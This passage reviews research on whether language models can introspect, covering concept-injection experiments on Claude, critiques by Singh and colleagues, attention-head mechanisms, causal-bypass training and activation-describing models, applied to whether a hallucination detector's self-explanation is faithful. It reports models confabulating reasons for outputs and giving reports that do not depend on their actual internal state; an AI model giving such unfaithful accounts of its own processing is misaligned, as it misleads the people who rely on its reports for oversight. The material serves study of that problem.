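- **Metacognitive representation:** before or while it makes the report, the model internally represents the fact that it is unsure. A state that merely makes the word "unsure" more likely is not enough.

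A model could meet the first criterion by luck. If it calls itself unsure about every obscure date, it will often be right without consulting any internal state. Lindsey therefore changes the state and looks for a change in the report, using a technique called concept injection:

1. The researcher records the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average for many other words. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept of dust.
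2. A new prompt explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. The researcher adds the numbers for "dust" to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. The text of the prompt stays the same.
4. A second model checks whether the answer reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and does so before the injected word has appeared in the answer.

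The last condition matters because a model could otherwise notice that it was writing about dust for no reason, which would violate internality.

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injection in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use reported one. A positive report was therefore informative, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The absence of a report meant little, because most injections did not produce a correct report. Some versions of Claude trained mainly to avoid refusals gave many false positives, as did models with no training beyond pretraining.

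Lindsey also checked whether the injections just made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase the share of yes answers to unrelated questions. But the wording of the question about injected thoughts mattered a great deal. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of cases without an injection and 42% with one, and only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A detector asked to explain a flag usually gets a question more like this one than like a detailed description of the experiment.

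Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining a flag, because it concerns the reason for an earlier output. Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes gave a reason for it. Its account of its intention therefore depended partly on earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but it was wrong about where the word came from.

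Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and warns that models may invent details around a correct report. In one answer, Opus 4.1 said that the injected concept of constellations felt like a sudden awareness. The experiment supports the model's identification of the concept but provides no evidence for its description of the feeling. The study also provides no direct evidence for the fourth criterion.

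### Simpler explanations for success

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that two kinds of experiment have not established introspection in a strong sense. Introspection in this sense requires that a report depend on something the input alone doesn't provide, which they call privileged access, and that the model represent facts about its own internal representations. The second requirement is close to Lindsey's fourth criterion.

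Singh and colleagues first examine a test in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some labeled examples, and have it predict the group for new sentences. Success may not show that the model has access to its activations, because a classifier trained on the initial numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them in context, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. In a related version, the labels came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical actions. When the researchers instead trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, so that the groups no longer had a recognizable meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group.

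Another test they examined is closer to hallucination. A prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as France's capital, and the model predicts how strongly its activations favor each answer. A classifier that saw only the codes for "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that created the conflict, was right in 50–57% of cases, while the models were right in 42–54%. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifier learned from many more examples than the 30 in the models' prompts. But it does show that predictions this accurate don't require access to the conflict inside the model. Seo and colleagues' classifier exposed the same problem by predicting Llama's errors from the questions alone.

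Concept injection avoids this problem because the text never changes, but Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same cases. They therefore added a third condition that makes the situation unusual without any injection, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it.

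Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B largely reproduced Claude's results when the only options were an injection or nothing. But they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because only its developer, Anthropic, can change its activations. They conclude that success in the original test is not enough to establish introspection, but accept that the models may still have some introspective ability.

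This objection matters more when the model's report is specific. A report that "something is unusual here" could be accurate and useful to a reviewer even if the model can't distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. But a general sensitivity to anything unusual would not support a much more specific claim, such as "I was unsure about the date", because the model might be reacting to an odd format or a rare name.

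### From an internal change to a report

Two further studies examine how a model turns a change in its activations into an answer about that change. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains ten labeled words. The researchers inject a concept at one of the words or at none, and the model has to say which word it was or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the answer from text it has already written.

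| Model | Correct place named after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time. These averages are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials. They also combine formats with very different results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama named a place in about 87% of the runs without an injection. A developer who tested only one format could badly misjudge how often the reports are false.

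Zou and colleagues traced the answers to small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly determine which place it names. The researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one place with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' place in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' place in 3–5%.

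When researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore contain information about a change without reporting it. If something similar holds for uncertainty, a detector might report that it was sure even when its activations contained a signal of doubt.

Singh and colleagues treat detecting an anomaly as an alternative to introspection, but Zou and colleagues hold that a model that detects an internal change is introspecting if its report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words. Their experiments provide good evidence that the reports depend on the injected change, but a concept added at one of ten words is very different from a doubt that arises while a model checks a summary.

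Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that locating an injection may also be easier than it seems. They injected changes into one of nine sentences and compared OLMo 3 32B's answers with a probe's at several points in the model's training. Early on, the probe found the right sentence in 98.3% of cases, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

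The probe scored above chance (37.2%) even before training, when the model's weights were random. So the injection leaves a trace that travels through the network even when the model has not learned to monitor it. A model can learn to report such a trace without general access to its own computation. The results also depended heavily on the setup. When an injection of the same strength entered at a later layer, the trained model found only 37.7% of the sentences.

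### Training a model to report its own state

A developer might try to fix unreliable reports by recording an internal value, such as the activation of one neuron, and training the model to report it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with several kinds of internal value in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They found that a model can learn to give accurate reports without using the value it reports on, which they call causal bypass.

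If a neuron usually has a value of 3 on French text and 0 on English text, a model can learn to report 3 whenever the text is French and be right nearly every time. If a tester then sets the neuron to 0 while the model processes French text, a report based on the neuron's actual value would be 0, but this model will still report 3. In most of Tang and colleagues' tests, ordinary training produced reports that closely matched natural values but tracked artificially changed values poorly, especially for neurons in later layers.

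Their remedy is to change the value during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the changed value. Training minimizes

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{changed}} + \beta\,L_{\text{drift}}$$

The first term is the error in reports on natural values, the second is the error on values the researchers have changed, and the third grows as the model's ordinary output diverges from the original model's. The weights *w* and *β* balance the three terms. With this method, the reports followed the changed values much better and remained accurate on natural ones. They also generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of text.

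But the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training. The main experiments used models with one or two billion parameters, and the reports on neurons were numbers from an added output layer, not sentences. This ability is still far short of what a model would need to explain its flags.

The problem applies to detectors that state their confidence. A developer could train one on scores from a probe and find that its reports match the scores on new texts. But the detector might have learned only that obscure names and exact dates tend to get low confidence. A report such as "I was unsure about this date" would then usually be accurate, even though the uncertainty didn't cause it.

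### A second model that describes the first

A developer can also train a separate model to do the describing. It receives activations from the detector together with a question in ordinary language, and answers in words. LatentQA and Activation Oracles are examples of this approach. The result is another question-answer record, except that the questions are about the detector instead of the text. An invented record for the council summary might look like this:

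| Question about the detector | Second model's answer |
|---|---|
| Was it unsure about the cost of the repair? | Yes |
| What did it compare the cost with? | The figure in the minutes |

The second model is also a language model, so it can make up these answers. The activations carry information about the text as well as the detector's processing of it, so the second model might identify the topic as a council's spending and infer that a sensible detector would consult the minutes. If the flag came from the length of the sentence instead, the record would be as misleading as the post-hoc explanation in the original example, but it would look more authoritative because it came from the detector's activations.

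Two of the controls described above could expose such guesses. A tester could give another model only the text and the same questions. If that model answers equally well, the activations may have added nothing. The tester could also change the relevant activations and ask again, as Tang and colleagues did with neurons. An unchanged answer would suggest that the second model did not use the state it was asked to describe.

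Some questions may also be impossible to answer. Tang and colleagues point out that methods which pass on the activations for a single token can't recover attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on one token when it processes another. Whether the detector used the £2.1 million in the minutes depends partly on those weights.

Researchers who train models to describe activations have found that a model explains its own activations better than another model does. Singh and colleagues don't see this as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. They argue that a model already works with its own activations, while a different model first has to learn to translate them.

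### "I flagged this because I was unsure"

This explanation claims that the model was unsure and that its uncertainty caused the flag. The first claim can be true without the second.

A reviewer can look for supporting evidence of uncertainty by rerunning the detector or, if she has access to the activations, by using a probe. Neither would establish what caused the flag. The injection experiments show that some models can sometimes report an artificial change to their activations, which is a reason not to dismiss every self-report as invented. But none of those experiments involved hallucination flags, and they don't show that a particular report about uncertainty is trustworthy.

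The missing experiment would change a detector's uncertainty and record the effect on both the flag and the explanation. A tester could raise or lower the measure of self-judgment from Lu's study, or a similar one fitted to the detector, while keeping the summary and the minutes the same. After each run, the detector would give a verdict and report how sure it was.

| Does the flag change? | Does the report change? | Likely meaning |
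|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The state affects both, so the explanation may be faithful |
| Yes | No | The state affects the flag, but the report doesn't depend on it |
| No | Yes | The report depends on the state, but the state didn't decide the flag |
| No | No | Neither depends on the state, or the change was too weak |

As in the repair test, the tester would need a control, here random changes of the same size. She would also need cases where the text itself is confusing, to see whether the detector's reports distinguish uncertainty about a claim from a general sense that something is odd.

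In the first row, a detector that has just written "hallucinated" could also read its own verdict and infer that it was uncertain. To rule this out, the tester could insert the same verdict in every run before asking about uncertainty. If the report still follows the changed state, the detector can't have inferred it from the verdict.
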